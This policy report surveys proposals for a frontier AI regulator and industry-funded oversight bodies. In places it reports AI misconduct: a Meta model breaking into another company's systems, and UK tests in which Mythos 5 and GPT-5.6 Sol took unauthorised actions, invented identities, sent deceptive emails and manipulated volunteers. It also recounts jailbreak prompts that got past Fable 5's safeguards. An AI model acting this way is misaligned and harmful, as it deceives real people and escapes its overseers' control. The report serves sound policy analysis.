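# Proposals for a frontier AI regulator and for regulatory sandboxes

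## What a safety regulator does and who oversees frontier AI now

A frontier AI regulator is a proposed public body that would oversee frontier models, the most capable general AI systems of their time, and the handful of companies that train them. The idea draws on older agencies, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the bodies that oversee aircraft and securities brokers, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what medicines Americans can buy. Supporters disagree about how much power the regulator should have and who should pay for it. Others oppose creating a new body, or would start with supervised trials of new products.

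As of December 2026, no agency in the United States, the European Union or Britain has a standing power to make a company wait for permission before releasing a frontier model. These proposals respond to that gap, but China comes closer to having such a power, so the usual claim that nobody anywhere can license a frontier model overstates it. Under interim measures that the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued in 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service able to sway opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm. In practice, officials test the service and the company launches once the registration goes through, which amounts to approval before release. The tests mostly check for forbidden content, especially political content, and the measures exclude models that a company keeps for research or for its own staff.

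In June 2026, the United States government took a model off the market in one evening, even though the country had no licensing law.

### The jobs a regulator can do

Regulating a product can mean writing rules, approving products, inspecting, punishing or investigating accidents. Agencies mix these jobs in different proportions. US car safety regulation is almost entirely rule-writing. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration sets standards for brakes and airbags, and carmakers certify their own cars and sell them without prior approval. The FDA approves new drugs, and no company may sell one until the agency has read the trial results and agreed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at every operating US nuclear plant. The Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019 for breaking an earlier privacy order. The National Transportation Safety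 Board investigates airliner crashes and recommends changes, but it cannot write rules or fine airlines.

A government can assign one of these jobs without the rest. Much of the debate over an "FDA for AI" is about approval, and someone who opposes an approval requirement may still want inspectors or an accident investigator.

Approval and design standards apply before harm occurs, while fines, recalls and lawsuits mostly come afterward. The economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) argues that safety rules work better when a company could never pay for the damage it caused or would probably escape a lawsuit. Liability works better when the company knows far more about the risk than officials do, and it costs less to run because courts get involved only after something has gone wrong. The choice is hard to settle for frontier AI partly because it fits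 both descriptions. The damage from a catastrophe could exceed any company's assets, and the companies understand their models better than governments do.

Agencies also differ in how much politicians can influence them. In the US, an independent agency usually means one whose leaders serve fixed terms and whom the president cannot dismiss merely over a disagreement. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for instance, has five commissioners on staggered five-year terms, with at most three from one party. This protection from dismissal has come before the Supreme Court. An agency funded by industry fees is less exposed to pressure from the legislators who set budgets, though perhaps more exposed to pressure from the firms that pay the fees. The American and British bodies that now test frontier models are units inside government departments and have none of these protections.

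Some proposals would temporarily loosen rules instead of adding them. A regulatory sandbox is a time-limited scheme in which a firm tries a product under a regulator's supervision. The regulator often also grants a waiver, which lets the firm ignore a named rule for a set time and on set conditions. Engineers use "sandbox" for something unrelated, an isolated computing environment that keeps a program away from outside systems, and the word often appears in AI news in this sense. In August 2026, for example, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that a Meta model had broken into another company's systems during a security test. Irregular, the firm whose misconfiguration had given the model internet access, emphasised that this was not a sandbox escape.

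### Where the frontier begins

A law about frontier models needs a test for which models it covers, and the most common test is how many additions and multiplications were used to train the model. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but most state bills still use the number as their reference point, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of US and foreign rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The threshold is a total for the whole training run, not a rate per second, although engineers write "FLOPs" for both. A leading AI chip of 2023 performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so 30,000 of them would need a little over three months to reach the threshold.

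A compute threshold is useful because a developer can tell before training a model whether it will apply. Its weakness is that developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of compute. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, gave this as a reason for vetoing S.B. 1047, a stricter state bill, in 2024, warning that smaller models could prove "equally or even more dangerous". The EU sets its threshold for the heaviest duties ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, and also lets the Commission's AI Office designate a smaller model that it considers a systemic risk.

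In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI listed three models with estimated training compute above 10^26 operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. CSIS concluded from these estimates that California's law would in practice reach only xAI and OpenAI. That conclusion seems too narrow. The list has no Anthropic or Google model above 10^26, probably because those companies don't publish their training compute, and Anthropic published a compliance framework for the California law in December 2025. Without published figures, outsiders often cannot tell whether a given model falls under the law.

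Some laws also set a threshold for company size. In California and New York, the full set of duties applies only to developers that pass 10^26 operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, which spares universities and start-ups. A Michigan bill would instead cover developers that spent over $5 million in compute on the model itself and over $100 million across their models in the previous twelve months. CSIS interprets these thresholds as an attempt to cover DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with a reported training cost of only about $6 million.

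A third approach is to test what the model can do. The federal government chose this approach in June 2026, using a benchmark of hacking ability. Testing measures the dangerous ability directly, but no one knows whether the rules apply to a model until someone tests it, and the government's benchmark is classified.

### The United States: voluntary, with exceptions

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department unit called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, does most federal AI testing. It has no regulatory powers and gets access to models before release because developers have agreed to provide it. OpenAI and Anthropic signed up first, and CSIS reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials by finding thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own.

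Mythos also led to Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which Trump signed on 2 June and the Federal Register published on 5 June. Some accounts give a different date, perhaps partly because the White House had abruptly shelved a nearly identical draft in late May (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other trusted partners, and may help choose those partners. Participation is voluntary, and under Section 3(c) nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or "preclearance" of new models.

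Ten days later, a government directive led Anthropic to shut down two models anyway. On 9 June, the company had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cyber defenders. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it received an export control directive on 12 June barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

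The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. A senior official instead blamed Anthropic's response to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Outsiders have little evidence for deciding who was right, because Anthropic tested its own product and had a commercial interest in returning it to sale, while the government at first gave the company only verbal evidence.

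The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks proactively, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but refused more harmless coding requests. CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a post that the department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (quoted in Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026).

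Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, two White House offices asked it to limit the model to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first such request to an American company before a launch. Quartz (2026) reported roughly 20 partners. CAISI evaluated the model while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions, and OpenAI released it widely on 9 July.

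A White House official denied to Axios that this was a licence, saying, "No such permission is required or granted." The official also said, in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 8 July, that the June order bars mandatory licensing, but the order's text doesn't go that far. Under Section 3(c), the order creates no licensing power itself, but it leaves in place any powers the government has under other laws, including export control. Because Lutnick spoke of approval while a colleague denied that any existed, a developer could reasonably conclude that it should ask for permission.

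Neither company liked the experience. OpenAI wrote in a blog post, quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 27 June, that such a process should not "become the long-term default". But Anthropic backed a government power to block unsafe deployments, provided that it came through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

The voluntary framework that the order called for was ready by 3 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but the administration has not published it. From what Nolan gathered, it covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but does not clearly define either condition. Officials from several agencies run the review. The framework appears to exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, including the Chinese releases that most worry US officials. Smaller labs fear that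 customers will come to prefer models the government has reviewed. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the result a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of one of several bills before Congress, wants a civilian agency to conduct the reviews openly.

Next came a set of promises. On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which some reports list under the name of its AI business, xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control:

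- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from breaking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes the problems

Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It creates no legal duty, though it mentions that laws might follow.

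Deadlines for the companies were announced on 3 December. Each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The commitment on board committees is weaker, since the companies "will aim" to convene them by the same day, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline to finish any of their work. A company could therefore meet every December deadline before its auditor has started work or any technical controls are in place.

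Binding American rules come from the states. California's S.B. 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties with a 72-hour reporting deadline and creates a small office in the state's financial regulator. Its penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both laws are meant to prevent catastrophes, which they define as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. Neither state requires developers to get permission before releasing a model.

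Drafters put compulsory outside audits into both the California and New York bills and then removed them, according to CSIS. Illinois S.B. 315, which CSIS listed in mid-2026 as recently approved, keeps its audit requirement. State AI laws may not last, because a December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge them in court and the administration wants Congress to override (preempt) them.

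### The European Union: real powers, used after the fact

The EU's AI Act has the strongest enforcement provisions in the West. A developer whose model passes 10^25 operations in training must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A voluntary Code of Practice describes how to meet these requirements. It calls for outside evaluation, but a developer can skip this if the model resembles one already considered safe or if it can't find a qualified evaluator.

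These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents and, if those are insufficient, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to it, including its source code if necessary. If it finds a breach or a serious risk, it can order the developer to fix the problem, restrict the model's sale in the EU, or have the model withdrawn or recalled. Fines run up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the EU's Court of Justice can review them.

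None of this amounts to a licence. A company that has notified the Commission can launch its model the next day, and the Commission then has to build a case. If anyone can download the model, a recall order may come too late to matter because people will already have copies.

### Britain: testing by invitation

Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the government's science and technology department. No statute gives it a right to access models or the power to penalize companies, so it tests models with companies' permission. For example, Anthropic lists the institute among the groups that spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch.

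In the institute's cybersecurity tests in July 2026, Nolan reported, Mythos 5 took 17 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models invented GitHub identities, sent deceptive emails and manipulated volunteers who maintain real software. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and turned off key safety filters, so the count is weak evidence of how often an ordinary user would see such behaviour. The institute published the finding and began tightening its own network controls, but it had no power to order either company to act.

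| Body | Inspect or test models | Fine | Block a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | By agreement | No | No |
| US Commerce Department, under export law | No general power | For breaches of export controls | Yes, by barring foreign nationals |
| California | No; receives reports | Up to $1 million per violation | No |
| New York (from January 2027) | No; receives reports | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | No |
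| European Commission | Yes | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Yes, but no approval before release |
| UK AI Security Institute | By agreement | No | No |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Yes, for public services | Yes, under other laws | Yes, before public launch |

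## The case for a national agency with power to refuse permission

The strictest proposal would require frontier developers to get a licence. A national agency would examine each frontier model, and the developer could not use or sell it until the agency approved it. Supporters concede that officials know less about the models than the engineers who build them. They still want approval before release, because the damage would fall on people outside the company and a court would act only after it was done.

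### Why ask permission first

Most people a frontier model could hurt have no dealings with its developer. A bank that buys access to a model can test it, bargain over the contract and cancel. A hospital that loses its patient records to a hacker using the same model has no such leverage. The developer earns money from the bank and pays little of the hospital's loss, so it has reason to accept more risk than the hospital would.

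The developer also holds nearly all the evidence, including failed tests and near misses, and outsiders see only what it publishes. An ordinary enforcement agency has to discover a problem inside a company before it can act. Licensing requires the developer to produce its evidence before it can earn anything from the model.

Competition makes this worse. Suppose three companies plan to release similar models in the same month, and one of them finds a flaw that would take six weeks to fix. If it waits, its rivals take the customers. A rule that holds all three to the same test removes that disadvantage. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a plan for federal law published on 2 June 2026, argues that AI is starting to speed up AI research, which will sharpen competition, and that no single company should decide how fast the technology advances. Such a rule only works among companies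 that the law can reach, though, and an American agency has little power over Chinese developers.

Finally, some damage is permanent. Nobody can recall a pathogen, or a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) once strangers have copied them. Fines and lawsuits come only after the damage is done, and California's maximum fine is only a thousandth of the damage its law counts as a catastrophe. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, argued in remarks prepared for a July speech that the worst security failures often come when officials "recognize a threat but fail to act until after a crisis", according to Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026).

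Only the argument about permanent damage specifically supports a licence. Compulsory insurance could make a developer pay for harm to strangers, auditors could examine the evidence it holds, and a common safety standard could stop rivals from undercutting one another. A power to refuse permission is worth having if a model could do irreparable damage before anyone had time to respond. People who think such damage likely tend to favour a licence, while those who think it remote see licensing as a slow way to get what audits would provide.

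Events in 2026 added a more practical argument. The government had already stopped Anthropic from offering Fable 5 and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, though no statute sets out when it may do so. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticises the administration for "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". Warner and four other Democratic senators objected to the same unpredictability in an August letter, summarised in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). A statute could supply written criteria, a deadline and an appeal. Even a company that dislikes licensing might prefer that to a directive that takes effect the same evening.

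### From Altman's testimony to OpenAI's blueprint

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability, with the power to take the licence away. Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues, 2023) gave the idea its fullest early defence. The paper argues that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers cannot reliably keep a released model from doing harm, and that capabilities spread quickly through theft, imitation and open release. It proposes safety standards, a duty to register and report, and some means of enforcement, the strongest of which is a licence. It is more cautious about the licence than about the rest, and it acknowledges that regulation could slow innovation or favour leading companies.

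Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, published a framework that September. It called for an independent body to license developers of advanced general-purpose models if they tested models before deployment and reported incidents. A later bill, S. 5616 in the previous U.S. Congress, would have put a review office in the Commerce Department. Its sponsors cited testimony that the government might lack the authority to respond to extreme risks from frontier models. Congress passed neither proposal, and according to CSIS, agreement formed instead around a milder requirement that developers write and publish a safety framework.

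The stronger idea returned in 2026. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, called for a body like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses every US power reactor. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, drew a comparison with aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration certifies a new type of aircraft before it carries passengers. In September, *The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein, 2026) proposed a five-member commission that could write rules, demand reports, impose penalties and issue emergency orders. Cass Sunstein is a law professor who once ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations. He left open whether the commission should license anything, and he doubts that the Supreme Court would let Congress make it independent of the president.

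OpenAI now asks for less than Altman did in 2023. Under its June blueprint, the most capable models would have to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI had the staff and funding. CAISI could recommend fixes but not approve or block anything. The developer would decide whether to release the model, publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could go ahead without penalty. ARI notes that Anthropic and Google have also published federal blueprints. After the Fable 5 affair, Anthropic went furthest of the companies in public by backing a statutory power to block unsafe deployments.

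The drug-regulator version goes back to *Safe before sale* (2023), a report by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body. *Safe before sale* examined how the FDA regulates novel, high-risk products such as implants. The maker carries the burden of proof, the agency can see detailed evidence throughout development, and oversight continues after the product goes on sale. A drug company needs the FDA's clearance years before launch, when it first wants to give an experimental drug to a human volunteer, though the phrase "FDA for AI" usually brings to mind a single yes or no on launch day.

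### One model from notice to recall

The steps below illustrate how such a system might work. They combine features of several proposals with some invented details, and no law yet works this way. Suppose a company plans to train a model called Heron with 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the usual American threshold. The training takes about three months on 100,000 chips.

In January, before it starts training Heron, the company files a notice that gives the size of the training run, the location of the data centre, the measures that protect the weights from theft and the points at which staff will pause to test the model. The agency can inspect the security, but it cannot judge what Heron can do because the model doesn't exist yet. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, contains a more limited version of this step. It would bar a large developer from developing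 or operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file, but the statement would list little more than names, addresses, owners and contacts.

In April the company submits a written safety argument. One of its claims is that Heron cannot give a novice meaningful help in making a pathogen. The company can support this by showing either that Heron lacks the knowledge or that its filters reliably block the answers. If it relies on the filters, it also needs evidence that determined attackers can't bypass them.

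The law also has to specify how safe a model must be. Under the FRONTIER Act, the test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose Heron has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected loss is $100 million, and a model that earns its users billions passes easily. If the true chance is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model may fail, yet nobody can currently tell those two probabilities apart with any confidence. The test also weighs customers' gains against strangers' losses, which is hard to reconcile with the argument that strangers never agreed to the risk.

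In May the agency runs its own tests. It can use classified weapons knowledge that the company doesn't have, an advantage OpenAI also cites in favour of federal testing. If the testers get past Heron's filters in 3 of 200 attempts, the agency could refuse permission outright. More probably, it would attach conditions, letting vetted security firms use Heron while the company repairs the filters, then allowing a wider release after a second round of tests. Either way, it would give written reasons, and the company could appeal to a court.

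The rule for late decisions matters as much as any of this. If the agency runs late, a company has to wait under a true licence but can release its model under OpenAI's plan. An agency with too few testers would therefore delay releases in the first system and become a formality in the second, and a legislature could cause either outcome by underfunding the agency.

After release, the company reports incidents and tells the agency when it changes the model. Developers update models constantly, so the law must distinguish small changes from those that need a new review. The FRONTIER Act counts a change as substantial if it calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Its examples include new features, new ways for customers to retrain the model, and the release of the model's weights.

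Then in September a user publishes a prompt that disables Heron's filters, and the agency orders a recall. If Heron runs only on the company's servers, the company can switch it off the same day, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. A recall would do little if the company had published the weights, so the agency would probably demand stronger evidence before approving an open-weight release.

### Training, internal use or release

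Heron's company asked for permission before selling the model. By then its own engineers might have been using Heron for months to write code and run experiments, and a law that applied only at release would not have covered that use.

This gap became more important in November 2026. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than their public ones, that these models have been hard to control in internal tests, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. If a rule applied only at release, a company that judged its model too dangerous to sell could go on using it indefinitely, and the agency would never examine the most dangerous models. The rule might encourage this,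 since the company could avoid a review by not releasing the model.

A model in internal use can still do damage. Someone may steal it, or it may break into outside systems while carrying out a task. It may also help build its successor faster than anyone can check the work. ARI therefore counts internal use as deployment and would make developers file quarterly figures on how far AI has taken over their research, such as the share of computing power used for autonomous work. Developers would have to report a major change within four business days. OpenAI's blueprint ties the CAISI evaluation to public release, but it also calls for certified outside assessors to examine powerful internal models periodically.

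Requiring permission even earlier, at the start of training, would cover every large run, but the agency would have to judge a model before anyone knows its abilities, which is the problem that Anderljung and colleagues described. Requiring developers to notify the agency and meet security requirements makes sense at that stage, but a refusal would rest mostly on guesswork.

The first internal use of a model looks like the best moment to require approval, and it matches the FDA's control over human trials. It is also the hardest moment to define, because developers have to run a model to test it, and engineers gradually go from testing it to relying on it, with no launch date to mark the change. A statute would need to name a visible event, such as the day the model first gets internet access or permission to change the company's own code. Requiring approval at this point would also involve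 officials in daily research, which many companies would resist far more than a check before launch.

### What the American texts would do

None of the main American texts would create a full licensing system like Heron's. Their provisions range from testing without a veto to emergency powers to halt a model during training.

| Text | Who decides | What triggers review | Length of review | Power to block | Penalties |
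|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure AI Act (S. 5061, Warner) | National Security Agency tests; developer decides | Entry into commerce | 21 days' access before release | No | At least $100,000 a day |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (S. 2938) | Energy Department | Release of a model above 10^26 operations | No fixed length | Only if the developer skips the programme | At least $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk in development, internal use or deployment | No routine review; orders last up to 45 days, then 90, renewable | Yes, in an emergency | Up to $10 million a day for defying an order |
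| Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune draft | Under negotiation | Release of the most advanced models | Not public | Yes, with appeal to a federal court | Not public |
| OpenAI blueprint | CAISI tests; developer decides | Public release | A deadline set by law | No | No amount given |
| ARI blueprint | Federal regulator; courts for long halts | Internal or public deployment | Continuous examination; emergency halts last 72 hours unless the regulator goes to court | Yes, including recall | No amount given |

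Warner's July bill depends on the government getting access to the model. A developer would hand over the weights and the software needed to run them, according to *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding. The National Security Agency would then share guidance that the developer could ignore. The bill has no provision for testing that takes longer than 21 days. It avoids the weakness of compute thresholds because it covers any model that performs well, or could with modification, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health (U.S. Senate, 2026). A board would design the tests used to decide which models qualify.

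The Hawley-Blumenthal bill comes closer to a licence. It would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department within 90 days, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938* (2025). Developers would have to submit their most powerful models before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. But a developer that took part and got alarming results could apparently still release its model, because the bill doesn't set a standard the model has to meet.

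The FRONTIER Act has the most developed blocking power. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has promoted it with him. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, internal use or deployment by provisional order, after a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to rule on it. A provisional order would expire after 45 days at most. While it was in force, the Secretary could replace it with a final order, which would last 90 days and need a new finding for each renewal.

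Except on constitutional claims, courts could review only final orders, so a company could lose a model for six weeks before any judge considered the facts. The standard may also be looser than it sounds. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as one that is foreseeable and material. Read literally, these definitions require the risk to exist now, but the disaster could be years away. A court might well read them more narrowly.

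The main difference from a licence is that the Secretary must show that a model is dangerous, rather than the developer having to show that it is safe. To help the Secretary learn of dangers in time, the largest developers, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private assessor licensed by the Commerce Department. The assessor would report at least every six months, cover internal use as well as released models, and alert the Secretary within 72 hours if it found an imminent catastrophic risk.

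Another clause would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The clause is a response to what happened in June, but it might not have prevented those events, because the government could say that an export directive rests on another ground, such as keeping technology from foreign nationals.

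The bill's threshold is also flawed, because officials could raise the 10^26 figure but not lower it. If more efficient training put a dangerous model below that figure, only Congress could bring it back under the law. ARI would have the regulator adjust the number in either direction and eventually replace it with a test of capability.

The ARI plan calls for government examiners modelled on those the Federal Reserve keeps at the largest banks. If there is a dispute over whether a safeguard is adequate, the plan says further development or deployment should stop until someone settles it. If examiners can raise such a dispute, they can hold up a release much as a licensing agency would. The plan's emergency halt looks milder than a licence, since it lasts only 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it. The whole scheme would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

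### The prospects in Congress

Obernolte and Trahan had started with a larger bill. Their June draft, the Great American AI Act, ran to 269 pages and would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. *The Great American AI Act*, the draft text hosted by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), already included the test weighing benefits against catastrophic risk that reappeared in the FRONTIER Act.

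In September, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their companies' products could threaten human existence. Hawley and Blumenthal then pressed for a vote on their bill, writing that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering innovation, and President Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax.

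The most promising talks were in the Senate, where Majority Leader John Thune was working with Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Their draft would have made developers design their products to prevent catastrophes and let the government block models it judged unsafe, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, drawing on a Reuters report. The senators disagreed about who should test the models. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

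The same day, Warner asked the Senate to pass a different bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, by unanimous consent. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that Cruz objected, and one objection is enough to defeat such a request. Cruz, who was negotiating a power to block models, therefore stopped the only oversight bill that reached the Senate floor that week. His positions are compatible, since he may simply prefer his own text, but they show how far apart people who all say they want a law can be.

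The November midterms improved the odds somewhat. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks the Democratic gains could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) agrees that the new members want stricter rules but notes that any bill must survive a presidential veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Any bill in the table that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

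### Britain's debate

Britain could turn the AI Security Institute, which already tests frontier models, into a regulator, as the London campaign group ControlAI proposes. In its 2024 manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, but the government has not introduced a bill. A parliamentary committee called for one in September 2026. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

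The institute could not act on its July cybersecurity tests, which is a fair argument for giving it new powers. However, companies may be less open with testers who can fine them or stop a launch.

The effect of a British licence would also depend on its trigger. If it applied at release, it could keep any company's model out of the British market, though the model would stay on sale elsewhere. If it applied to training or internal use, it would not cover most American developers, but it would cover Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London.

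## The case for an industry-funded body under government supervision

A licensing agency would have to recruit experts in frontier models on government salaries and rewrite its rules as fast as the models change. Several proposals from 2026 would give most of that work to a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that writes and enforces binding rules for its industry under a government agency's supervision. Nearly all take as their starting point the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American securities brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

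### How brokers and power companies regulate themselves

Firms that trade securities for customers must join FINRA, and so must their individual brokers, even though FINRA is called "self-regulatory". It has more than 3,000 member firms, and industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget (Thomas, *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, 2026).

FINRA writes the rules and the SEC approves them. A full rewrite of a rule goes out for public comment first and often takes a few months. A minor change applies as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it. The SEC also requires a majority of FINRA's board to come from outside the industry, and the board currently has 12 public governors and 10 from brokerages.

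If FINRA's examiners find that a brokerage let an employee trade clients' accounts just to earn commissions, FINRA can fine the firm, suspend it, make it repay the clients, or bar the employee from the business for life. The firm or the employee can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, then to a federal court. Because membership is compulsory, a permanent bar ends a broker's career, just as losing a government licence would.

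The electricity grid has a similar arrangement, in which the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for power companies and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission supervises it. The commission can order NERC to propose a standard on "a specific matter", but it cannot impose consequences if NERC's response is inadequate, as Thomas notes in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026). The SEC has more power over FINRA because it can "abrogate, add to, and delete from" FINRA's rules itself, though it rarely does so.

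Both bodies depend on statutes. Without a statute, a private body cannot make anyone join, and rivals who agree on common rules risk an antitrust case.

### The proposals of 2026

Mark Thomas, then a Harvard law student, published the first of these proposals in April. As evidence of competitive pressure, he noted that Anthropic had just dropped a safety guarantee for new models, explaining that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and that OpenAI had cut its testing time. Thomas wanted Congress to build on the Frontier Model Forum, a voluntary association that every major lab except xAI had joined, by making membership compulsory and its rules binding. The body would deal only with catastrophic risks such as biological weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure and AI systems acting on their own. If a model scored above a set threshold on a test of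 biological risk, for example, its developer would have to run further tests before release, and the body could suspend the model if the developer skipped them.

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, published on 25 June 2026, linked to Thomas's article and called the body a frontier AI regulatory organisation (FARO). Google asked for less than Thomas did. Each developer would write and follow its own safety framework, and an outside firm would audit its compliance once a year. Before releasing a substantially new model, the developer would attest to the FARO that it had followed its framework. Audits against common technical standards would begin once those standards existed.

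Google compares the FARO to bodies that write and enforce binding rules, but Google's president of global affairs, Walker (2026), calls the audits "voluntary" in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*. The American Medical Association, one of Google's precedents, doesn't fit the comparison either, because doctors can decline to join it and state boards issue their licences.

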